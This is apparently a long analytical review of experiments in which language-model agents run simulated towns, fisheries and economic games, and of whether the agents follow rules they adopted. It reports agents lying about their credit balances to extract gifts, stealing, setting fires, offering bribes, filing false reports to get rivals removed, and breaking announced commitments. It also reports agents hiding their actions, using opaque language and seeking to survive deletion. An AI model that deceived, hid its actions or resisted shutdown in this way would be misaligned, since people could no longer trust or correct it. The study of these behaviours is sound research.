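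Removals and new tools therefore count as automatic execution, but an article that requires agents to pay a tax or test their claims works only if they know about it and act on it. Akkil and colleagues mention a summarized constitution in the prompt, but the prompt template they print only has a line directing agents to the town hall for details. In most of the earlier experiments, the adopted rule was in the agent's prompt when it acted. Here an agent may have to look the rule up or remember it from the vote, so following it would be somewhat better evidence that the agent respects the group's decision.

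### What the designers prohibited

The designers wrote the town's five original articles, which cover how to amend the constitution, the duty to take part in civic life, the need to back up claims with evidence, responsibility after a change of identity, and how to earn credits. None of them bans theft, assault or arson.

Those bans are in the agents' prompts and the tool descriptions, and some are weakly worded. The prompt lists punching and intimidation as ways to raise Influence, one of an agent's four needs, and then adds that physical violence is criminal. It describes stealing as illegal, risky and "not recommended". The arson tool's description calls arson an extreme criminal act, to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent could read that as permission if it had decided its character was vengeful.

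The designers imposed all of these rules. If no agent in a world punches anyone, the agents either obeyed the designers' prohibitions or had no wish to punch anyone. Neither would show whether they follow rules they adopted themselves.

The town also had no working punishment for these crimes except a vote by seven of the ten agents to punish or remove the offender. Agents could file complaints at the police station, but nobody acted on them, according to *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), which studied the released logs to rebuild the town and test punishments in it. The paper also concludes that crime gave the criminal nothing of value and that Influence had no effect, although the agents' prompts suggested otherwise.

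### Five worlds

| World | Articles added | Votes in favor | Crimes | Verified deceptions | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 32 | 98% | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemini | 12 | 55–85% | 683 | 5 | 10 |
| Mixed | 15 | about 55% | 237 or 352 | 12 | 3 |
| Grok | 0 | few votes | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | no votes | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the crime totals come from a company blog post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The table has two totals for the mixed world because the blog post gives 352, while the counts for individual agents in Akkil and colleagues' paper add up to 237. Neither document explains the difference. The paper says it counts punches, thefts and arson as crimes, but the figures for an agent called Kade also include an act of intimidation.

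The Claude world was the most active legislature. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor. Fortune (2026) took this to mean there was little disagreement, and Akkil and colleagues call it rubber-stamping. The voting rule alone could produce much of that figure. A proposal passed automatically on its sixth yes vote, so the last three agents never had to vote, and their opinions may be missing from the record. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal is consistent with this. About 325 of the votes were in favor, enough to give six to only 54 of the 58 proposals, so not every proposal passed.

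The same agents committed no crimes but told the most verified lies. In a typical case, an agent announced that it had no credits, would soon shut down and needed one credit, while the town's ledger showed that it had credits to spend. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false pleas. Agents could see their own balance in every prompt, so they probably knew these claims were false. They were free-riding on their neighbors' generosity, but the count exaggerates how often this happened, because a plea sent to five agents counts as five. All 29 of the Claude world's flagged deceptions came from about six episodes. The 11 that were not pleas for credits were part of two declared experiments in spreading false claims.

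The flags in the Claude world began only on the tenth date in the log. A study that ended before then would have found a society with a long constitution, no crime and no detected fraud.

It's unclear whether the false pleas broke any rule. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the explicit prohibitions given to every agent, but they define this category of misconduct as actions that "break no explicitly prohibited rule". The prompt and tool texts they print contain no ban on lying.

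The ledger matters because the first round of judging was poor. Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 logged actions and flagged possible deceptions. Only 12 of its 28 flags in the mixed world held up when checked against the records. Some of the rest were true reports of theft or arson that Gemini had labeled as fabrications. Ye and Steinhardt's judge tended to make the opposite error, missing violations.

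**The Gemini world** added 12 articles while its crimes rose almost steadily to 683 and were still rising when the run ended. We can't tell whether the agents were breaking their own laws, because Akkil and colleagues don't describe the 12 articles. If one of them banned arson, every later fire broke a rule the group had adopted, but if they were all about research standards, the fires broke only the designers' rules.

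**The Grok world** became violent within hours. Blackbox, the town's intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and Anchor immediately hit back. A little over an hour later, Flora, the resource strategist, threatened Anchor, saying "tax evaders pay first," and then stole Anchor's credits. That world's constitution never imposed a tax.

All ten agents were dead within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues read the logs as showing that they died from lack of energy rather than violence, in some cases while they still had credits they could have spent on recharging. Mira, the behavior analyst, begged for one credit while holding about 15, and never recharged. Akkil and colleagues count this as deception, but Mira may simply have been confused, since it let its energy run down without spending the credits it had.

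The Grok agents also offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered five bribes. Across all the worlds, the checks confirmed only two vote deals. In one, two Grok agents each cast the vote they had promised, without payment. In the other, in the mixed world, the recipient returned the money. No bribe went through, because the payment never arrived, the target voted the other way, or someone returned the credits.

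**The GPT-5-mini world** recorded two crimes, and its agents all died within seven days because they neglected to keep themselves alive. They submitted proposals but never voted on them. By the count of crimes this was a very law-abiding society, yet Article 2 of the designers' constitution requires every agent to take part in town hall proposals and calls non-participation a violation of civic duty. All ten agents broke it. (Article 3 says that silence is permitted, so even a conscientious agent might have been unsure.)

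The GPT-5-mini world's low total is also partly due to inactivity. The Gemini world had about 340 times as many crimes, but its violation rate as a share of all actions was about 13 times as high, at 5.3% against 0.4%.

**The mixed world** added 15 articles with much more disagreement, and only about 55% of votes were in favor. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini in this world, committed 216 of the 237 violations (91%) in the paper's breakdown. Crimes rose quickly and then leveled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some internal restraint. In its blog post, Emergence AI mentions a much simpler reason, that seven of the ten agents had died.

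### The tax on doing nothing

The number of new articles doesn't measure whether agents obeyed them. Akkil and colleagues call compliance "a separate empirical question that this indicator does not address". Answering it would require picking an article and checking what agents did after the vote.

The tax on inaction is the obvious rule to check for compliance. On the first day of the Claude world, Flora proposed redistributing credits from stagnant agents. Six others voted yes, and the record marks the proposal as implemented. The published account doesn't include the tax rate, how stagnant agents were identified or who would receive the credits. It also doesn't report any agent paying or refusing to pay.

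A proposal labelled "implemented" may not have taken effect. In the mixed world, the town hall gave that label to a proposal to create a new agent, Lux, but Lux never appeared in the town. The audit later counted a reference to Lux as misinformation, which seems harsh given that the official record described the proposal as implemented. The label on the inaction tax could mean that the administrator collected the credits, in which case agents had nothing to obey. It could also mean that the administrator changed some setting, or only added a paragraph to the constitution.

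If agents had to pay one another by hand, the payments can't have amounted to much. Voluntary transfers in the Claude world averaged 0.81 credits per agent per day:

0.81 × 10 agents × 15 days ≈ 120 credits

Those 120 credits would include any tax payments, along with gifts and whatever agents obtained through false pleas. The Claude world also ended with a Gini coefficient of 0.48, where 0 means all agents have the same number of credits and 1 means one agent has them all. Akkil and colleagues associate a well-functioning, redistributive economy with a coefficient below 0.40 and transfers above 1 credit per agent per day, so the Claude world met neither criterion. These results don't show that any agent evaded the tax, because the agents were busy and perhaps none of them ever counted as stagnant.

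The released data could show whether agents paid the inaction tax. The ledger lists every transfer with its time, and the logs list every action. A researcher could use the text of the tax to work out which agents it covered each day, then compare what they owed with what they paid. Neither Akkil and colleagues nor Hyland-Wood and colleagues report checking compliance this way for the inaction tax or any other article that agents wrote.

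It is even harder to tell whether agents followed the rule on wagers. Akkil and colleagues mention "wager accountability" as a topic of the Claude world's new articles but describe no wager made under it. A test would need a record of a bet, its result and whether the loser paid.

A third measure, Anchor's "Falsifiability Standard", also from the first day, required all public research claims to be testable. Later in the run, Anvil asked Spark to publish a claim that both knew to be false, as part of a pre-registered experiment on how the town would react. Akkil and colleagues describe the falsifiability articles as rewarding this kind of deception. A false claim can be testable, so Anvil and Spark may have followed the standard while deliberately misleading everyone else. If so, the article influenced behavior, but the published material doesn't show how many ordinary research claims met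 it.

The closest thing to an example of agents adopting a measure and then acting in line with it comes from the mixed world. The survivors passed a "Seventh Node Welcome Protocol" to prepare for Lux, an agent that never came, and Kade and Lovely, the community anchor, published a long letter welcoming it. Without the protocol's text, we can't tell whether it required the letter or Kade and Lovely simply chose to write one.

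Some agents may not have known which articles were in force. Flora, in the mixed world, announced that Article 15 was active, although the town had rejected it. Another agent voted on a proposal that failed, then claimed 37 hours later that it had passed.

It is also unclear how much of their laws the agents came up with themselves. Under their role descriptions, Flora is to push for "taxes, bounties, penalties, redistribution" and make doing nothing expensive, and Kade is to wager resources and bet publicly on predictions. Article 3, which the designers wrote, already required proof for claims of discovery. As with Thorin's tax rate in *Project Sid*, the agents voted for these laws, but the designers had supplied much of the content.

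Emergence AI does report one adopted measure that took effect on its target, the removal of Mira. Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Agents in Rehm's fishery, by contrast, usually voted against removing themselves. Mira's removal is not evidence of compliance, though, because removals are automatic.

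### The same models in different company

Four models appeared both in single-model towns and in the mixed town, so Akkil and colleagues could compare how often each broke the rules in the two settings. These figures cover only the designers' prohibitions.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own kind | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
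| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Akkil and colleagues attribute the Grok agents' tenfold drop in the mixed world to "normative suppression", in which the Grok agents adjusted to neighbors who mostly rarely broke rules. This may be true. Violence in the Grok world came in chains of punches, threats and thefts, and a Grok agent whose neighbors don't hit it has less to retaliate for.

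But the two figures don't cover the same characters. Grok played all ten roles in the Grok world but only three in the mixed world: Genome the scientist, Anvil the engineer and Blackbox. It no longer played Anchor, whose role is to "manufacture productive conflict" through means including physical confrontations, or Flora, whose role is to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". If those two roles accounted for much of the Grok world's violence, the average would have fallen in the mixed world even if the other models' agents had no influence on Grok's.

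Some evidence supports this. In one study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave a later Grok model all ten roles, and Anchor committed 90% of the crimes. But Kade's violation rate in the original Grok world was 3.6%, so Anchor can't have been the only offender there. Comparing how Genome, Anvil and Blackbox each behaved in the two worlds would separate the effect of an agent's role from the effect of the agents around it. In the mixed world, Blackbox committed nine of the three agents' ten violations and Genome committed none.

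Anchor, Flora and Mira all ran on Gemini in the mixed world, but Anchor committed three violations (a rate of 0.6%), while Flora committed 114 (7.8%) and Mira committed 102. Akkil and colleagues conclude that violation rates follow the model and not the role, which is hard to reconcile with this gap.

The Claude result rests on three actions by a single agent, Kade, which broke no rules in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, Flora burned Kade's home twice and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. This looks like retaliation, since Kade targeted only the agent that had attacked it, and complaints to the police led nowhere. Emergence AI instead presents it as evidence that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, but Lovely, the other Claude-backed agent, lived in the same town as Flora and committed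 no violations.

(The fires are another case where the numbers disagree. An appendix attributes 56 of them to Flora, but the table of violations has 28 for Flora and 55 for the whole town.)

These results come from a small sample. Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and found the same general outcome each time, such as collapse or stability, but they published figures from only one run per world. They warn against reading the results as a ranking of models or as proof of what caused the differences. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' version of the town suggests how much chance could matter, since three runs with identical rules and no enforcement ranged from 0 to 33 crimes. Chance is unlikely to explain differences as large as 683 crimes against none, especially if the pattern held across repeated runs, but it could easily explain Claude's change from 0 to 0.04%.

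Akkil and colleagues also chose cheaper models over the flagship versions because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. They note that the flagship models might behave differently. Far stronger models have come out since. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly, because the original Grok model is no longer available and Emergence AI hasn't published the engine that runs the town.

### The second season

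Emergence AI started a second season on June 29, 2026. The company's head said in a JDN interview, *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), that the ten characters and their roles stayed the same. The new season added models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, as well as "black swan" events, which the designers introduce without warning the agents.

华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, describes results from seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days. Unexpected behavior included phishing attacks and false information. Agents gave in to social pressure, tried to hide what they were doing and developed a language that human observers found hard to understand. When they thought humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

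In one staged scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted on that basis to "kill" another agent, the town's most severe sanction. The first season's agents, by contrast, had let hundreds of crimes go unpunished. The reported findings don't show whether any of the seven worlds followed the articles it adopted.

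## Free-riding without punishment, and what punishment changes

Most of the agents described so far had made agreements that nobody could enforce, and some kept them anyway. This contrasts with Thomas Hobbes's seventeenth-century claim that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", meaning that people keep their agreements only if somebody can punish them for breaking them.

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested Hobbes's claim on people in *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992). Eight participants repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool, which paid well until the group put too much into it. In some sessions they could discuss strategy face to face. In others they could pay a small fee to fine another participant. The researchers compared each group's profit from the pool with the most it could have earned.

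| What participants could do | Share of the maximum profit | After subtracting fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | – |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk once, with fines the group chose to have | 93% | 90% |

Talk alone worked much better than Hobbes would have predicted. Fines alone left people worse off than having no fines, because the fees and fines cost more than the extra restraint was worth. Groups that talked and then chose to have fines did best. Their members broke the agreement in about 4% of decisions, compared with about 42% in groups that talked and rejected fines. Because the groups chose whether to have fines, part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups that wanted them and those that didn't.

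### Paying to punish

Economists often study free-riding with the public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot instead of taking from a shared lake. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = (20 − own contribution) + 1.6 × total contributions ÷ number of players

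With seven players, the payoffs look like this:

| | A player who contributes 20 | A player who contributes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 20 | 32 | – |
| One player contributes 0 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 |

The group earns the most when everyone contributes. But a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributes (1.6 ÷ 7), so each player earns more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do.

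If players can punish each other, each punishment token costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3. A lone free-rider gains 15.4 tokens by contributing nothing, so five punishment tokens would still leave it slightly ahead, while six would make free-riding a loss. The six other players could do this by spending one token each. But each would rather save its token and let the others punish, which is a second form of free-riding.

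Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had language-model agents play this game for 15 rounds, seven at a time, all running on the same model. In each round, an agent first joined one of two groups. Members of the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 further tokens on punishments or rewards, and a reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1. Members of the other group couldn't punish or reward anyone. Every agent saw anonymous records of what members of both groups had contributed in recent rounds. The agents couldn't talk, and their identity numbers changed every round, so they couldn't build reputations or warn a particular free-rider.

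The prompts gave agents no goal and no standard for how much to contribute, so an agent that contributed nothing was free-riding but not breaking a rule. Agents also picked their groups individually rather than by vote. The experiment therefore tests how agents behave when others can punish them, not whether they follow rules they adopted.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the group without sanctions | Contributions of 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
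|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.4% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.1% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 1.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 2.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 57.1% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 52.4% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 72.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

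The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the other four, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents worse at cooperating. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because all five rows come from OpenAI's o-series, three of them are o3-mini at different settings, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort had only one run each. Within o3-mini, contributions rose as the model reasoned more.

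The results are also from early 2025. Two later reasoning models, GPT-5 and o3, did well in Borah's resource game when all agents had equal power. This makes a general rule about reasoning models doubtful, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding, because agents faced less temptation in that game.

Some agents may have cooperated because they didn't notice the dilemma. One Llama agent wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, contributing all 20 tokens instead of none lowers an agent's own payoff by 15.4 tokens, unless the others make up for it with rewards. An o1-mini agent, by contrast, observed that its group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation" and correctly worked out that it would earn most by contributing nothing.

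### Who needed the threat?

For three of the reasoning models, contributions of 5 tokens or less were almost exactly as common as choices to join the group without sanctions. With o3-mini at high effort, both shares were 29.5%. These agents seem to have contributed when others could punish or reward them and kept their tokens when nobody could.

The two rates also match for o1-mini, to within about three percentage points, in six further runs that changed the multiplier, the number of tokens or the terms of punishment. They don't match in a run that described the game as a community project, where o1-mini agents chose the group without sanctions 71% of the time but made such small contributions only 46% of the time.

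Deterrence may not explain this, because the agents that joined the sanctioning group may have been the ones that already planned to contribute. Group size also matters. On average, only about two of the seven o1-mini agents were in the sanctioning group, and in a group of two, a player gets back 0.8 of every token it contributes, so it loses only 0.2. (A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 tokens for each token and should contribute everything out of self-interest.) In the one run where a punishment token took away 1 token instead of 3, o1-mini's contributions didn't fall, though the weaker punishment should have been less effective if agents were carefully weighing the threat.

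GPT-4o-mini agents didn't need the threat of punishment to contribute. They gave more than 5 tokens in every round, including the 41% of rounds they spent in the group without sanctions. GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished anyone and earned more than any other model's agents, although they weren't the most generous. The possibility of punishment might still have influenced these agents. Testing that would have required a version of the game in which no group could punish.

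Punishment was expensive. Before any punishment, an agent can expect to earn 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed, including the 20 tokens it can either spend on sanctions or keep. Agents running o3-mini at high effort should therefore have earned 47.5 tokens a round, but they earned 37.0. They would have earned 40 if they had contributed nothing and not punished one another. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's participants had the same problem when they could fine one another but not talk.

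*Corrupted by Reasoning* bases its design on a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens and 93% of them chose the sanctioning group by the end. People punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, while every model's agents gave more rewards than punishments. Llama's agents matched human contributions with hardly any punishment.

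Joining the sanctioning group may also have looked more attractive to the agents than it was. The community-project prompt mentions the extra 20 tokens only for that group and lets members keep whatever they don't spend. A sample record shows an agent in the other group also receiving 20 tokens, and the average earnings make sense only if this was normal. But an agent relying on the prompt could have joined for the money, with no interest in enforcing anything.

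### Submitting to a sovereign

Hobbes argued that people should escape a "war of all against all" by submitting to a ruler powerful enough to keep the peace. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a now outdated model, would do the same. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, rob another agent, offer a trade or give something away.

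The agents hardly needed to rob for food. A day of farming yields food equal to the agent's land times a random number between 0 and 1, so an agent with 10 units of land averages 5 units of food a day, five times what it eats. However, the prompts described agents as self-centered and free of ethical constraints, and stated that robbery could raise their social position while farming couldn't. In the early days of one run that Dai and colleagues chart, more than 60% of actions were robberies.

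The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the robber's chance of winning depends on the difference in strength:

P(robber wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(robber's strength − victim's strength))

Strength averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so most fights are close to even. A robber one standard deviation above average beats a victim one standard deviation below it only 60% of the time. The prompt includes advice that victims concede only after losing many times to the same robber. An agent could therefore submit to a neighbor that won by luck rather than strength.

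An agent that concedes becomes the robber's subordinate permanently. Under its new prompt, it "must always accept" the superior's actions and can't act against the superior. The superior may take any amount of its land and food. In return, the superior is supposed to protect it against outsiders and punish anyone in the group who cheats it in a trade. If the superior later concedes to another agent, all of its subordinates come under that agent too, so power can concentrate quickly. In the charted run, everyone had the same sovereign by day 21.

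Across 85 runs, behavior changed a great deal once a single sovereign had emerged.

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Part of this follows from the rules of the simulation. The simulator doesn't let a subordinate resist when its superior robs it. Its obedience is therefore automatic and isn't evidence of compliance, even though the agent accepted the arrangement by conceding.

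The drop in robbery is harder to explain this way. Subordinates could no longer rob the sovereign, but their printed instructions don't forbid them from robbing one another, so each still had seven of its eight possible victims. Fear of the sovereign isn't an obvious explanation either, because the instructions promise punishment for outsiders who rob and for group members who cheat in trades, but not for robbery within the group. None of the four actions is a punishment, so the sovereign could presumably punish a robber only by robbing it.

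The agents may have held back because their prompts now described them as familiar members of one group. They might also have learned from weeks of fighting that farming was a better way to make a living. Starting some runs with a sovereign already in place would help separate the effect of the sovereign from the effect of time.

Trade increased because agents made more offers, not because they became more willing to accept them. Agents accepted about a third of offers before the sovereign emerged and 30% afterwards. No agent gave anything away in any run.

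Whether and how quickly the agents submitted depended on technical settings. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to unite under a sovereign, perhaps because they forgot how often they had lost. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its more probable answers, agents did nothing but rob and resist.

### Reporting fellow fishers

In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, the penalty is much clearer: an agent can lose its fishing rights and catch nothing for the rest of the run. Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds 3,000 fish. They spend the first of 15 rounds talking, and in each later round every agent can take up to 100 fish. The lake regrows fastest when it is half full:

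0.3 × 1,500 × (1 − 1,500 ÷ 3,000) = 225 fish per round

With 20 agents, that allows each of them about 11 fish. If they all took 100, they would empty the lake at the second harvest.

The experimenters imposed the norms, which contain no quota. In every prompt, they warned agents that violators could lose their fishing rights and asked them to report violations by others.

Half of the agents in each group were meant to be good and half bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on bad advice and insecure code, which have nothing to do with fishing. The other bad agents had prompts that told them to do whatever it took to win. Two of the three versions of this prompt also encouraged them to misuse the reporting system, either by hinting at it or by telling them to outright.

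The bad agents broke the norms more often, as expected. But violations were so common that bad agents can't have committed all of them. In a sample of 480 fishers, the cheaper of two language-model judges found at least one violation by 262 (55%), and the more thorough judge found at least one by 335 (70%). If half of the sample was bad, as in the experiment as a whole, then at least 95 of the 240 supposedly good agents broke a norm according to the thorough judge, even if every bad agent did so too. (These are shares of agents with any violation over a whole run, so the rate per action would be lower.)

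In the simplest version of enforcement, a single report removed the agent it named. This worked fairly well with the fine-tuned agents, whose reports in the fishery were mostly accurate. They had a selfish reason to report accurately, since a neighbor that overfishes leaves less for everyone else. The system failed completely with agents told to win at all costs, which filed so many false reports that most fishers lost their rights within three rounds, before overfishing had time to matter.

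Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of making reports harder to abuse. They scored each system by how well it removed violators while sparing agents that had followed the norms. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| What happens after a report | Fine-tuned | Told to win | Hint to misuse reports | Told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target loses its rights | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
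| A small model checks the report first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Same check, and a false report removes the reporter | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
| Reports count according to the reporter's record | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Same, with growing penalties for false reports | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best when agents were misusing reports on purpose. However, it can also remove honest agents that made a mistake. In another of Ye and Steinhardt's environments, where chatbots competed for users, it once did worse than random removal.

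The last system is more forgiving. Each agent has a reliability score based on its past reports:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + penalty)

The first false report adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A new agent starts at 2/3, which is just enough to trigger a check of whoever it reports. After one false report it falls to 1/3, so a second agent with the same record must report the same target to trigger a check. After two, it falls to 1/6. Persistent liars lose their influence but keep their fishing rights unless others report them for breaking the norms. Across all three environments, this system came first or second in 11 of 12 tests.

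These scores show only which agents lost their fishing rights and don't measure deterrence. Every condition included the warning about losing those rights, so no comparison shows whether it made anyone fish less. A useful test would run the same fishers without the warning or the penalty and compare their violation rates, counting only rounds before any removal.

### Deterring offenders or removing them

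For a penalty to deter an agent that weighs gains against losses, the expected penalty has to be larger than the gain:

chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain from the breach

In the seven-player game above, a free-rider gains 15.4 tokens but loses 18 if it receives six punishment tokens. To deter free-riding, the chance of receiving all six would have to be above 86%, or above 43% if the group doubled the penalty. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether agents are willing to pay to punish. The models mostly rewarded other agents, which may do little to deter a determined free-rider.

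The calculation also depends on the agent caring about what it would lose. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues added punishments to a re-creation of Emergence World in November 2026, punished agents usually went on offending. However, the study tested a single model, one agent committed most of the crimes, and the researchers had designed the system they were testing. An agent whose role is to provoke conflict may have no reason to worry about the next punishment, as a person might, unless the role also gives it something to protect.

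The firms in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market are a better example of penalties changing behavior. Their instructions concerned profit, so a penalty threatened what they were trying to increase. Penalties reduced their collusion, while a written ban had no reliable effect. We'd expect this if the firms were responding to the expected cost of collusion rather than simply obeying the text.

Taking away a fisher's fishing rights stops it from overfishing, even if it is as greedy as before. But removal depends on good evidence of who broke the rules, and it works best when there are few offenders. If the thorough judge in Ye and Steinhardt's fishery was right, a perfectly accurate system that removed fishers at their first violation would have removed 70% of them. The remaining fishers might have had a healthy lake, but it would be odd to say that the society followed its rules.

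Punishing an agent but leaving it in the group is a better test than removing it, because the agent can offend again. If it stops while similar unpunished agents carry on, the penalty probably changed its behavior. If agents that have never been punished become more careful once the threat exists, that is deterrence in the usual sense. An overall fall in violations isn't enough to show either effect, because removing offenders can also lower the total.

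A group can sometimes do without punishment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe an experimental marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court that examined complaints. Such a mediator is probably the best option for someone who just wants the trades to go through, but it prevents anyone from finding out which agents would have kept their side of the bargain without the guarantee.

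## Whether a stated commitment predicts the action

Without a mediator or a believable punishment, an agent's word may be all its neighbors have to go on. A fisher that promises to take 10 tons seems safer than one that promises nothing. Whether it is safer depends on a comparison:

prediction = chance of compliance among agents that committed − chance of compliance among agents that did not

Here are three invented villages of 100 fishers each:

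| | Complied after promising | Complied without promising | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village A | 47 of 50 (94%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 34 points |
| Village B | 47 of 50 (94%) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 0 points |
| Village C | 94 of 100 (94%) | nobody to compare | no figure |

The say-do gap, the share of commitments that agents go on to break, is 6% in all three villages. But a promise helps predict what an agent will do only in Village A. In Village C every fisher makes the promise, so an observer can expect about six of them to overfish but can't tell which ones.

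Promises can predict restraint without causing it, for example if the only fishers who promise are those who already meant to hold back.

Economists call a promise "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the theory that cheap talk can be meaningless, but can also be informative when the speakers' interests are close enough. Repeated dealings and a record of reliable behavior can make it more credible.

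### Promises the experimenters wrote

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games that last a single round.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering, 1 for leaving it to someone else, −5 if nobody volunteers |
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment of the dish minus an equal share of the bill |
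| El Farol Bar | Go or stay home | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 if more do, 0 at home |
| Fishing | Catch 0–5 fish | The catch, or 0 for everyone if the total exceeds 3 per fisher |
| Public goods | Contribute 0–5 tokens | Tokens kept plus an equal share of 1.5 times the pool |
| Weakest link | Effort of 0–5 | 3 × the group's lowest effort − 2 × own effort |

An agent reads the rules, what it has "publicly announced" and what the other players have announced, then chooses its "actual action" in private. The researchers assigned the agent's announcement instead of letting the agent write it, so that every model would face the same set of situations. The other players were only lines in the prompt.

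On average, models did something other than what they had announced in 56.6% of scenarios. These are the rates for groups of five:

| Model | Average | Fishing | Public goods | Weakest link | El Farol | Diner | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 76% | 82% | 83% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 78% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
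| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 74% | 21% | 56% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 56% | 83% | 47% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 57% | 48% | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-5-nano | 57% | 82% | 51% | 78% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 74% | 36% | 56% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 38% | 0% | 3% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| *An agent that ignores its own announcement* | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

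The last row shows the score expected from an agent that ignores its own announcements. Because each possible announcement came up equally often, such an agent would match its announcement by chance half the time when there are two options and one time in six when there are six, or 33% on average. GPT-5-mini's average is exactly this score. The average model kept about 43% of its announcements, so announcements predicted actions a little better than chance.

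In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 ordered the expensive dish every time, whether it had announced the expensive dish or the cheap one, so its prediction score is zero. In every public goods scenario, Qwen3-30B contributed exactly what it had announced, so its announcements predicted its contributions perfectly.

In El Farol games with groups of three, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B always did the opposite of what they had announced. An observer who knew this could have predicted every choice, so a say-do gap of 100% can be more informative than one of 50%. Half of these reversals would have lowered the agent's own payoff if the other players had done as they announced, which looks more like a mistake than a strategy.

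### Who gained from the broken promises

Shi and colleagues sorted each deviation by whether it raised the agent's payoff and whether it hurt the group, again assuming everyone else did as announced. They then calculated how often models deviated in each way when they had the opportunity.

| Kind of deviation | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|
| Agent gains, group doesn't lose | 72.9% |
| Agent gains, group loses | 38.4% |
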